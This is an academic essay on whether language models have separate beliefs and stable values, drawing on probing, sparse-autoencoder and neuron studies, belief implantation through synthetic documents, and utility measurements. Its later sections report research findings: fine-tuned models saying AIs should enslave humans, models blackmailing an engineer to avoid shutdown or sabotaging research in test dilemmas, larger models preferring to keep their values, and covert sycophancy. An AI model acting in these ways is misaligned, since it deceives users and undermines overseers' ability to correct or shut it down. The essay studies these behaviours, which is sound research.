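Atomists and holists disagree about what gives a belief its content, but most assume that a mind has separate beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks store information without having anything like separate beliefs. They concluded that if human memory works as those networks do, people have no beliefs either.

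Ramsey and colleagues began with a common-sense assumption they call *propositional modularity*, that beliefs are separate states with contents, which can come and go one at a time and can individually cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he relied on. Propositional modularity is compatible with the weaker kinds of holism, since nobody could have a belief about car keys without knowing something about cars and keys.

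Ramsey and colleagues trained their own network, which had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to classify sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which weren't among the sixteen. But each weight helped to store many sentences, so no part of the network was its belief that dogs have fur, and it made no sense to ask whether that belief had helped to produce some answer. They then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more. The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra sentence. Both stored the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues saw nothing in the weights and units that all networks storing it would share.

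The two networks have different weights, but different vehicles can have the same content, so the result doesn't show that one extra sentence changes every content, as the strongest kind of holist might claim. A moderate holist like Jackman can say that many different sets of weights give *dog* the same content. The result is a bigger problem for atomists, because Fodor's theory requires a symbol that dogs cause, and this network seems to have none. However, Ramsey and colleagues trained the second network separately, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a network that already stores many facts learns one more.

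### Finding single facts in a network

The argument applies only to networks that spread their information widely and whose hidden units don't individually stand for anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews later work suggesting that language models have more structure than this.

Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. A layer near the middle of the network was especially important. When they edited that layer so that the model answered "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The travel advice makes this look like a change to a single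 belief, but the edited model didn't respond to "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit may have changed something closer to an association between words.

Feng and colleagues looked for whole propositions in a model's activations. They gave the model short descriptions of who lived where, and trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. By combining the probes, they could tell, for example, that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. The third probe worked because when two concepts belong together, the model marks this by giving their activations matching values in one part of the activation space.

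These propositions were in the activations, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with facts stored in weights. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are currently active, from *dispositional* ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A model could have separate occurrent beliefs even if its weights stored everything together. There could then be a fact about which belief the model had relied on, as there is for Clouseau. It would still be unclear how a model could lose one stored belief and keep all the others, as Henry did.

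### Four conditions for a belief

Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about wildlife. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what more an internal state of a model would need to be a belief. They look inside models because the usual ways to find out what someone thinks, such as offering her bets, work poorly on them. A model can't receive money and may not want any. They therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. The better such a state meets four conditions, the more it is like a belief:

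- *Accuracy*: it mostly marks sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: its marks are consistent, and they cover combinations and rewordings of sentences. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true as well.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for every subject, so that a method for reading it from sentences about cities also works for sentences about plants.
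- *Use*: the model relies on it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers change the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper.

Coherence is the most clearly holistic of these, because whether a state counts as a belief about the cup depends partly on how the model marks other sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Davidson's view that isolated states that don't fit together wouldn't be beliefs at all. Accuracy resembles Davidson's charity, because it requires most of the marks to be right but allows any particular one to be wrong. Use is holistic only in the harmless sense that what a belief leads to depends on the system's other states. Uniformity requires a common format but doesn't make one belief depend on another. Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for including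 it is mainly practical, since without it researchers couldn't read a model's beliefs about new subjects.

All four conditions concern the mark, and the researchers already know what the marked sentences mean. The conditions therefore bear on whether a model has the attitude of belief, but they don't settle what a belief is about. An atomist can accept all four and still hold that *cup* gets its content from cups. A holist would say that the pattern of coherent marks also helps make the state about cups. Moderate holists could agree while allowing a fair amount of incoherence, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

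### What a list of concepts leaves out

Chalmers points out that if researchers find the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a model that believes a bank often denies loans to members of some group is very different from one that has this as a goal. Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. Its most ambitious form would be a *thought log*, a list of a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

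For Chalmers, a system can have *generalized* attitudes without having a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. This avoids the dispute over whether models really believe anything.

Existing methods fall well short of a thought log. A probe needs training examples whose answers researchers already know, and it finds only the propositions they thought to look for. Probes are also mainly suited to states like belief, and it isn't obvious how to train one for goals. Models can write out their reasoning, but what they write can misdescribe what led to an answer.

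A log would also need entries that mean the same thing at different times. The strongest form of holism implies that no two entries made at different times could record the same belief, even if the same sentence were written beside both. An atomist sees no difficulty with entries keeping their meaning. A moderate holist would expect most entries to keep their content from one moment to the next, but would want to know how much else in the log had changed.

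### Whether a model can be incoherent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a requirement to be consistent applies to language models, as it does to people. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't has made a mistake. A toaster can't make this kind of mistake, because the requirement doesn't apply to it.

They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant needn't have made any mistake. Developers first train a model only to predict text. The function of its internal states is then to help with prediction, and a false but simple picture of the world would serve that function if it helped the model predict well. The training text also contradicts itself constantly. On their view, a model with only this training therefore has no beliefs, and its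 states don't have to be consistent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states the additional function of being true. Those states can then be beliefs, and contradictions between them are faults.

Herrmann and Levinstein think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, yet people came to track the truth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a text predictor can't represent the world. It is less effective against Hofweber and colleagues, who allow that a text predictor might contain a true model of the world and ask only whether its states are *supposed* to be true. They also acknowledge the worry that human raters reward what they believe is true.

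Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. One asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities that the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, a, and all the ways of saying no, d. The strength of its belief in p is then

cr(p) = a / (a + d).

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and evasive answers 0.2, its strength of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, because the measure leaves out evasive answers. Its strength of belief in the opposite should then be 0.25. If asking about the opposite gives 0.4 instead, the model is incoherent, at least if that requirement applies to it. The measure assumes that the model answers honestly.

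An atomist can treat this incoherence as a fault in the model's reasoning that doesn't affect what its states are about. For a holist, the incoherence may also leave unclear which beliefs the model has, though a moderate holist would say this only if it were severe. So even if Hofweber and colleagues are right that text predictors aren't required to be coherent, a holist can deny that very incoherent ones have definite beliefs.

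### Reading truth from activations

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and record the activations at some layer. Calling this list of numbers h, they then look for a list of weights w and a number b such that

probability of truth = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. Here w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In an invented example with only two activations, let w be (2, −1) and b be 0. If "squirrels climb trees" gives the activations (3, 1), its score is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, and the probability is about 0.99. If "squirrels lay eggs" gives (1, 4), its score is −2 and the probability is about 0.12. The direction in which w points is the *truth direction*, and researchers test it on sentences they didn't use in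 training.

Probes of this kind can stay accurate when the topic changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained one on 200 questions drawn from an encyclopedic dataset and found that it also worked well on other collections of simple true and false statements. Changes in phrasing have caused more problems. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier probe whose training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentences with "not". Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

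An atomist could say that the early probe failed because it tracked something other than truth, and that the failure is not evidence about what *Paris* means to the model. A holist might take the failure as evidence that the model has no belief about Paris that fits with its other beliefs. But a bad probe can also fail on a model with coherent beliefs, so moderate holists have no reason to draw a conclusion about content until researchers have tried better probes.

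### Changes during a conversation

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs have to be stable over time. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth direction keeps working as a conversation goes on. They asked Google's Gemma 3 model yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They measured how well the probe separated right from wrong answers by adding up, over all the questions,

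score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer.

A positive total means that the probe is mostly right, and a negative total means that it has the answers the wrong way round.

In a simple test, the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The total became negative even for basic science questions. The probe may have found a direction for the answer the model was expected to give, rather than for truth. So they added opposite-day examples to the training set, to find a direction that marked the right answers whether or not the model was reversing them.

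They then inserted ready-made conversations into the model's context, as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it starts by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The improved probe still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the total became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

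| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% right | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues counted the model as correct when it denied having conscious experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The result was the same for the chakra questions, which had clearer answers. It was also much the same when the researchers had the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. A medium-sized version of the model changed less, and the smallest version changed little.

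Two further tests make it less likely that this shows the model changing its mind. In one, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the other, the model merely wrote a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and the readings hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's internal states adapt to whatever role it is playing, without a more basic change in what it knows or believes.

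None of this shows that the content of a state changed. Someone who stops believing in chakras can keep the same concept of them, and an atomist would say the same about the model. On the strongest form of holism, every turn of the conversation gives all the model's states new contents, and the steady readings for science questions show only that the new contents keep getting the same marks. A moderate holist can explain the pattern more naturally, since a conversation about chakras should change what the model treats as true about chakras but not about sound waves. But the pattern is weak evidence for any of these views, because the probe detects only the marks.

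The direction may also have had a constant content that nobody identified correctly. If it marks what the current speaker would accept, it matches the facts when the speaker is a truthful assistant but not when the speaker is a god. This is a form of Fodor's disjunction problem.

### Dictionaries of features and single neurons

A probe looks for one thing that researchers chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to list everything a layer represents. It is trained to rebuild the layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero at any moment. Each place on that list is a *feature*. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder built for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One was active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it,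 the model's replies kept returning to the bridge. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own feature.

If a model has a fixed set of concepts, two dictionaries of the same layer should list roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30% were shared. Some kinds of autoencoder agreed more than others. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

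The model was the same each time, so its contents can't have changed from one dictionary to the next. An atomist who thinks the model has definite symbols will have to say that many of the features aren't among them, and might look for the symbols first among the features the dictionaries share. A holist could say that content belongs to the whole pattern of activity, which can be divided in many ways, as a map can be divided into different squares. For a moderate holist, the difference between the two dictionaries matters only if they support different conclusions about what the model would infer or do.

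Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network and don't depend on how a dictionary was trained. Most researchers long thought neurons were hard to interpret, since a single neuron often responded to unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe what a model is doing about as concisely with neurons as with dictionary features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons have one main function.

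A well-known neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to foxes and flames. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A technical companion paper was still to come when he published these figures.

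In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts his new estimate for that model at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata is too quick to count neurons as having one meaning. One neuron responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which Cammarata explains as a single function that branched out during training.

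If Cammarata is right, large models don't meet one condition of Ramsey and colleagues' argument, that hidden units don't individually stand for anything. This helps atomists, who need symbols that things in the world can cause. A holist can reply that one neuron came to respond to "do it yourself" only because of how the phrase relates to "diy", so even a single neuron's content seems to depend on its neighbours. A moderate holist could treat what the neuron mainly responds to as its content and allow the related responses to vary. But neurons for *kill* and *humans* wouldn't distinguish a threat from a prohibition. Nanda similarly notes that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

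Even a neuron that always responded to the same thing might not keep the same content. Suppose a neuron responds to text about squirrels, and further training leads the model to infer that squirrels are machines from Mars. The neuron still responds to the same text. For an atomist, it has probably kept its content, provided the right causal link underlies the correlation between the neuron and squirrel text. For a holist, the content has changed, because the model now infers "machine" where it used to infer "animal". For a moderate holist, the answer depends on how many of the other inferences survived. The correlation is the same on all three views, so measuring it can't show which of them is right.

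Chalmers notes that researchers often add evidence about how a state is used by changing it and observing what the model does. This helps, but the effects can also vary with context. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along a single direction sometimes changed the model's answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation.

### Implanting a false belief

Slocum and colleagues gave models new beliefs and tested how well these fitted in with the old ones. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from believable news, such as a country withdrawing an application to join an international group, to "gravity follows an inverse cube law". One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tried three ways to implant each claim in the model Llama 3.3 70B:

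- *Prompting*: they put a persuasive statement of the claim in the model's instructions.
- *Direct editing*: they altered selected weights to replace one answer with another.
- *Synthetic documents*: they trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Without the web pages and a tag at the start of each invented document, the model tended to mention the new claim when answering unrelated questions. So adding one belief to a network can change how it responds on other topics, although researchers can limit these side effects.

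Slocum and colleagues tested whether the cake claim was connected to the model's other beliefs by setting tasks that didn't mention it. They asked for code to control a smart oven, safety rules about heat in commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The model's answers would change if it had connected the claim to what it knew about ovens, but not if it merely repeated "450" when asked about cakes. A second model judged which temperature each response fitted better.

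Prompting and synthetic documents passed these tests for most claims. The model given the new law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the rest. In this respect the edited model resembles Mrs. T, who could still say that McKinley had been assassinated but not whether he was dead.

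The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to reason from first principles, by asking them to find errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and by having another model argue against them for four turns. Models that had only been prompted often gave up the claim. Those trained on documents usually kept it and argued back, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. In a test with a different model, longer reasoning before answering made little difference.

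Lastly, they used an ordinary truth probe, which mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, both in prompted models and in those trained on documents. Since the prompted models often abandoned their claims under pressure, a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't firmly believe it. A stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, could still detect most of the falsehoods, though not the most believable ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary text, so its results needn't mean that the model disbelieved the claims.

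Holists will see these results as support for their view. The edited model lacks many of the inferences that normally go with a belief about baking temperatures, so on their account it has at most a state with some other content. But people usually say that in the successful cases the model now believes what it used to reject, which can't be true on the strongest form of holism. If learning about 450°F changed the content of *cake*, the new belief isn't about quite the same thing as the old one.

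An atomist can use the usual description, because *cake* has the same causal history before and after. For an atomist, the tests show how far a belief has spread through the model's reasoning. On any view, we should expect a belief about ovens to affect a maintenance budget. The results don't show that these effects are part of what the belief is about.

Moderate holists can say that the model has changed its mind about cakes, because nearly everything else it accepts about them is the same. They can also require a belief to have many consequences without insisting on any particular one, which fits how Slocum and colleagues score their tests. The inverse cube law of gravity is a harder case for them. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. Chalmers suggests that models whose verdicts depend on the prompt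 are cases of what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which there is no definite answer to whether someone believes something. An atomist could still say that the model's unsettled attitude is about gravity. A moderate holist could say the same only if enough of the model's other beliefs about gravity had survived the training, and Slocum and colleagues didn't measure how many had.

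## Can values be stably attributed to AI systems?

Slocum and colleagues could test whether an implanted belief had lasted because they had written the claim themselves and knew exactly what it said. A value such as honesty is very hard to state that precisely. For a model to still value honesty, it must still have the attitude of valuing, and that attitude must still be directed at honesty. Training could change either the attitude or its object. A model might come to care less about honesty while understanding it as well as ever, or it might care just as much as before about something that it still calls honesty but that is no longer honesty.

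### Honesty and a cracked bicycle

Suppose Sanjay asks a language model to write an advertisement for his old bicycle, and tells it not to mention a crack in the frame. The model has always refused to put false statements in advertisements because, it says, it values honesty and won't deceive people. But it leaves out the crack without complaint. After some further training, it refuses to leave out the crack and says that doing so would deceive buyers. There are at least three ways to describe the change:

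- *A new value*: the model always thought that leaving out the crack was deceptive, but it used not to mind this kind of deception.
- *A new concept*: its old concept of deception covered only false statements, and its new one covers omissions too.
- *A new belief*: it always understood deception as getting people to believe something false, and it has now learned that buyers who read nothing about cracks assume there aren't any.

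To test for a new value, one could ask the earlier model whether leaving out the crack is deceptive. If it says yes and leaves out the crack anyway, the later change was probably in its attitude. If it says no, the change was probably in its concept or its beliefs. Asking the later model about its old advertisements won't show which of the two changed, since it would call them deceptive either way. A better test is to tell it that the advertisement's only reader already knows about the crack. If the later model is then willing to leave it out, it is apparently still trying to avoid causing false beliefs, which suggests that it only learned something about buyers. If it still insists on mentioning the crack, it may have acquired a rule about disclosing faults and call anything that breaks the rule "deceptive".

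Suppose the later model is willing to leave it out. The positions on content still differ on what happened. An atomist can say that the model has a new belief but values what it did before. If its concept is about deception because of some link to actual deception, learning about omissions doesn't change the concept, just as learning about sponges doesn't change the concept *animal*. But on theories that fix content by function, content also depends on what the training rewarded. If raters had rewarded the model for mentioning faults whether or not an advertisement misled anyone, its internal state might have acquired the function of registering undisclosed faults. Then even an atomist could say that the concept had changed.

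For a molecularist, the answer depends on which inferences the concept requires. If it requires only the inference from "she deceived him" to "he came to believe something false", the model had the concept all along. If it also requires recognizing that silence can deceive, the earlier model lacked the concept and valued something narrower than honesty. On Lewis's more relaxed view, one missing inference wouldn't matter as long as the model made most of the others.

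On the strongest form of holism, the concept has changed, so the model can't value the same thing as before. But the same would be true if it had only learned a fact about koalas, so this verdict doesn't help us judge the effect of training on honesty. A moderate holist such as Jackman would probably say that the concept is the same, because what the model accepts about deception still fits deception better than it fits anything else. Block could say that the concept still refers to the same thing but has a new inner role, which Sanjay needs to know about to predict the next advertisement. For Brandom, the concept depends on what one *ought* to infer. If one ought always to have counted misleading omissions as deception, the earlier model was wrong about them.

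An interpretationist could describe the earlier model in two ways. It might have wanted to avoid deceiving people and thought omissions harmless. Or it might have known that omissions can be harmful and wanted only to avoid false statements. As with Ani's bets on squirrels, a difference in desire can make up for a difference in belief. If no further behaviour favoured one interpretation, there would be no fact about which was right.

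Buyers have less reason to care about these verdicts than one might expect. If the model were trained in the opposite direction, until it counted hardly anything as deception, an atomist could still say that it values honesty and is badly mistaken about what honesty requires. Such a model would be no better for someone buying a bicycle than one that doesn't care about honesty at all.

### Whether a model pursues anything steadily

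The bicycle example assumes that the model behaves consistently before training and consistently after it. Goldstein and Levinstein take seriously the possibility that models don't. Their worry runs roughly as follows:

1. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, given its beliefs. So to want something is to be disposed to pursue it by different means in different circumstances.
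2. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, as Murray Shanahan and others have observed.
3. So it is hard to find a single goal that the model's behaviour promotes.

For an interpretationist, instability across prompts threatens beliefs as well as desires, because to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Representationalists, who think that having a belief or desire requires an internal state with the right content and the right role, face the problem too. An internal state that represents honesty is a desire for honesty only if it guides what the model does consistently from one prompt to the next.

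Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies, that each session is a separate agent or that a single agent wants to please users. Both replies defend attributing desires in general, but they put this model's honesty in doubt. If each session is a separate agent, the agent that refuses Sanjay today and the one that refuses Ani tomorrow may both value honesty, but no single agent values it across both sessions. If a single agent wants to please users, it may avoid deception only when it expects them to approve.

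Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of planning in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the other role. A later version did not change its offers, but as the responder it asked for less if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein call such behaviour suggestive but not decisive. It could also be another case of instability, since the models' behaviour depended on which role they had played earlier. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing whether strategies in games survive changes to the prompt. They think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

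### Parrots, kayaks and human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a good deal of order in what models say they prefer. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to say which it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question both ways round and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best predicted the answers according to

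P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

One sign of incoherence is a cycle, as when someone prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to ten dollars, and ten dollars to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more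 likely to rank these futures low when the reversal was large, as if they preferred to keep their values, though the researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist being changed.

The low rate of cycles is good evidence that a model ranks these descriptions consistently when it answers this kind of question, but weak evidence about what the descriptions mean to the model. Putnam's argument suggests that the ranking would have just as few cycles if the model's concepts were about quite different things.

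Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b, so a rate of ten requires a difference of only 2.3a. If the model is fairly insensitive to the number of lives, a is small, and a slight preference between countries will appear as a very unequal exchange rate.

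Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o's preference for lives in some countries over others depended on the form of the question. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. When it had four possible answers, none of them neutral, it favoured some countries. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that for every pair.

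Mazeika and colleagues could reply that people sometimes say they have no preference between two teas and then always take the same one. They themselves note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked outright. The reply is fair if the aim is to predict what the model will do when it has to choose. But someone who always takes the same tea may not care which she gets, and we can't tell from a forced choice whether a model has a weak tie-breaking habit or a conviction that some lives matter more.

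Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 questions from opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the surveys. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

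### The same choice in an essay and on Reddit

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of utilities with 50 outcomes and five models, but varied what each model was doing when it chose. The model either answered the question on its own or made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering.

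The overall order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Ratios can exaggerate differences when a utility is close to zero, but the rate at which models traded money for human life also varied by a factor of nearly two. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

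These shifts are too large to be ordinary noise. In a related test in which models compared countries, changing the setting significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the amount of randomness in the model's answers. The bare question was often one of the settings that differed most from the others, so it was not a neutral baseline.

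Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increases with capability. In Trhlik and colleagues' tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting and the smallest model was the least sensitive. These findings are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently within each setting but differently across settings. Such variation would fit the idea that each session produces a separate agent, but it would also fit a single agent that writes what it thinks each audience expects. A human ghostwriter might argue one position in a newspaper and another on Reddit without changing her own values. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their view of what the user wanted.

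Precise exchange rates also require consistent amounts, not just a consistent order. If Ani would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, she should be willing to pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues used checks of this kind on models' estimates of what a person would pay, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026). Because the models were estimating someone else's preferences, this doesn't show that their own preferences are inconsistent, but it is a reason not to infer consistent amounts from a consistent order.

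### Choices that lead to work

A model can state a preference without acting on it, so some researchers have looked for preferences that affect what a model does next. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. But when they used the preferred outcomes as incentives for better work, they found no reliable effect, according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*. A model might already be doing its best, or it might not believe that its work would bring about the outcome. Even so, the models lacked one of the usual signs of wanting something, which is working harder to get it.

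Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version of it twice as long. Among tasks with the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetising words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A (the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67). In a third experiment, which used tasks from various occupations, this trend was much weaker and not statistically significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position.

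Models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 Elo points, meaning a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. But a model that valued honesty and disliked upsetting people might also avoid these questions, so as not to have to choose between the two. To distinguish it from a model that cared only about approval, researchers would have to make it answer and see whether it told the truth. The models' choices may also depend on something else that such questions have in common. Models labelled the questions' features for this analysis, and they agreed only moderately on the labels.

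### How far training spreads

If training changes a value, it should change behaviour in many situations, including ones that were not part of the training. Even narrow training sometimes has such broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The resulting model also gave harmful advice and said that AIs should enslave humans in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave answers like these to about a fifth of a selected set of questions. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The model therefore seems to have generalised something like a willingness to harm people, or the character of someone who has it, rather than the habit of writing bad code.

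Good behaviour can be harder to generalise. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model working on its own could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included more reasoning about the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

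The most efficient training used conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. Another method used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's detailed account of the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

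Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues think this kind of training probably removes the symptom without fixing the underlying problem.

A model that refuses to blackmail people only in scenarios like those it was trained on is better described as avoiding a certain kind of scenario than as valuing integrity. The success of the advice conversations is more encouraging because it suggests that the model may use the same concept of wrongdoing to judge other people's plans and to guide its own actions. But the tests measured what models did and said, so they can't show whether training changed the model's attitude to wrongdoing or changed what it counted as wrong.

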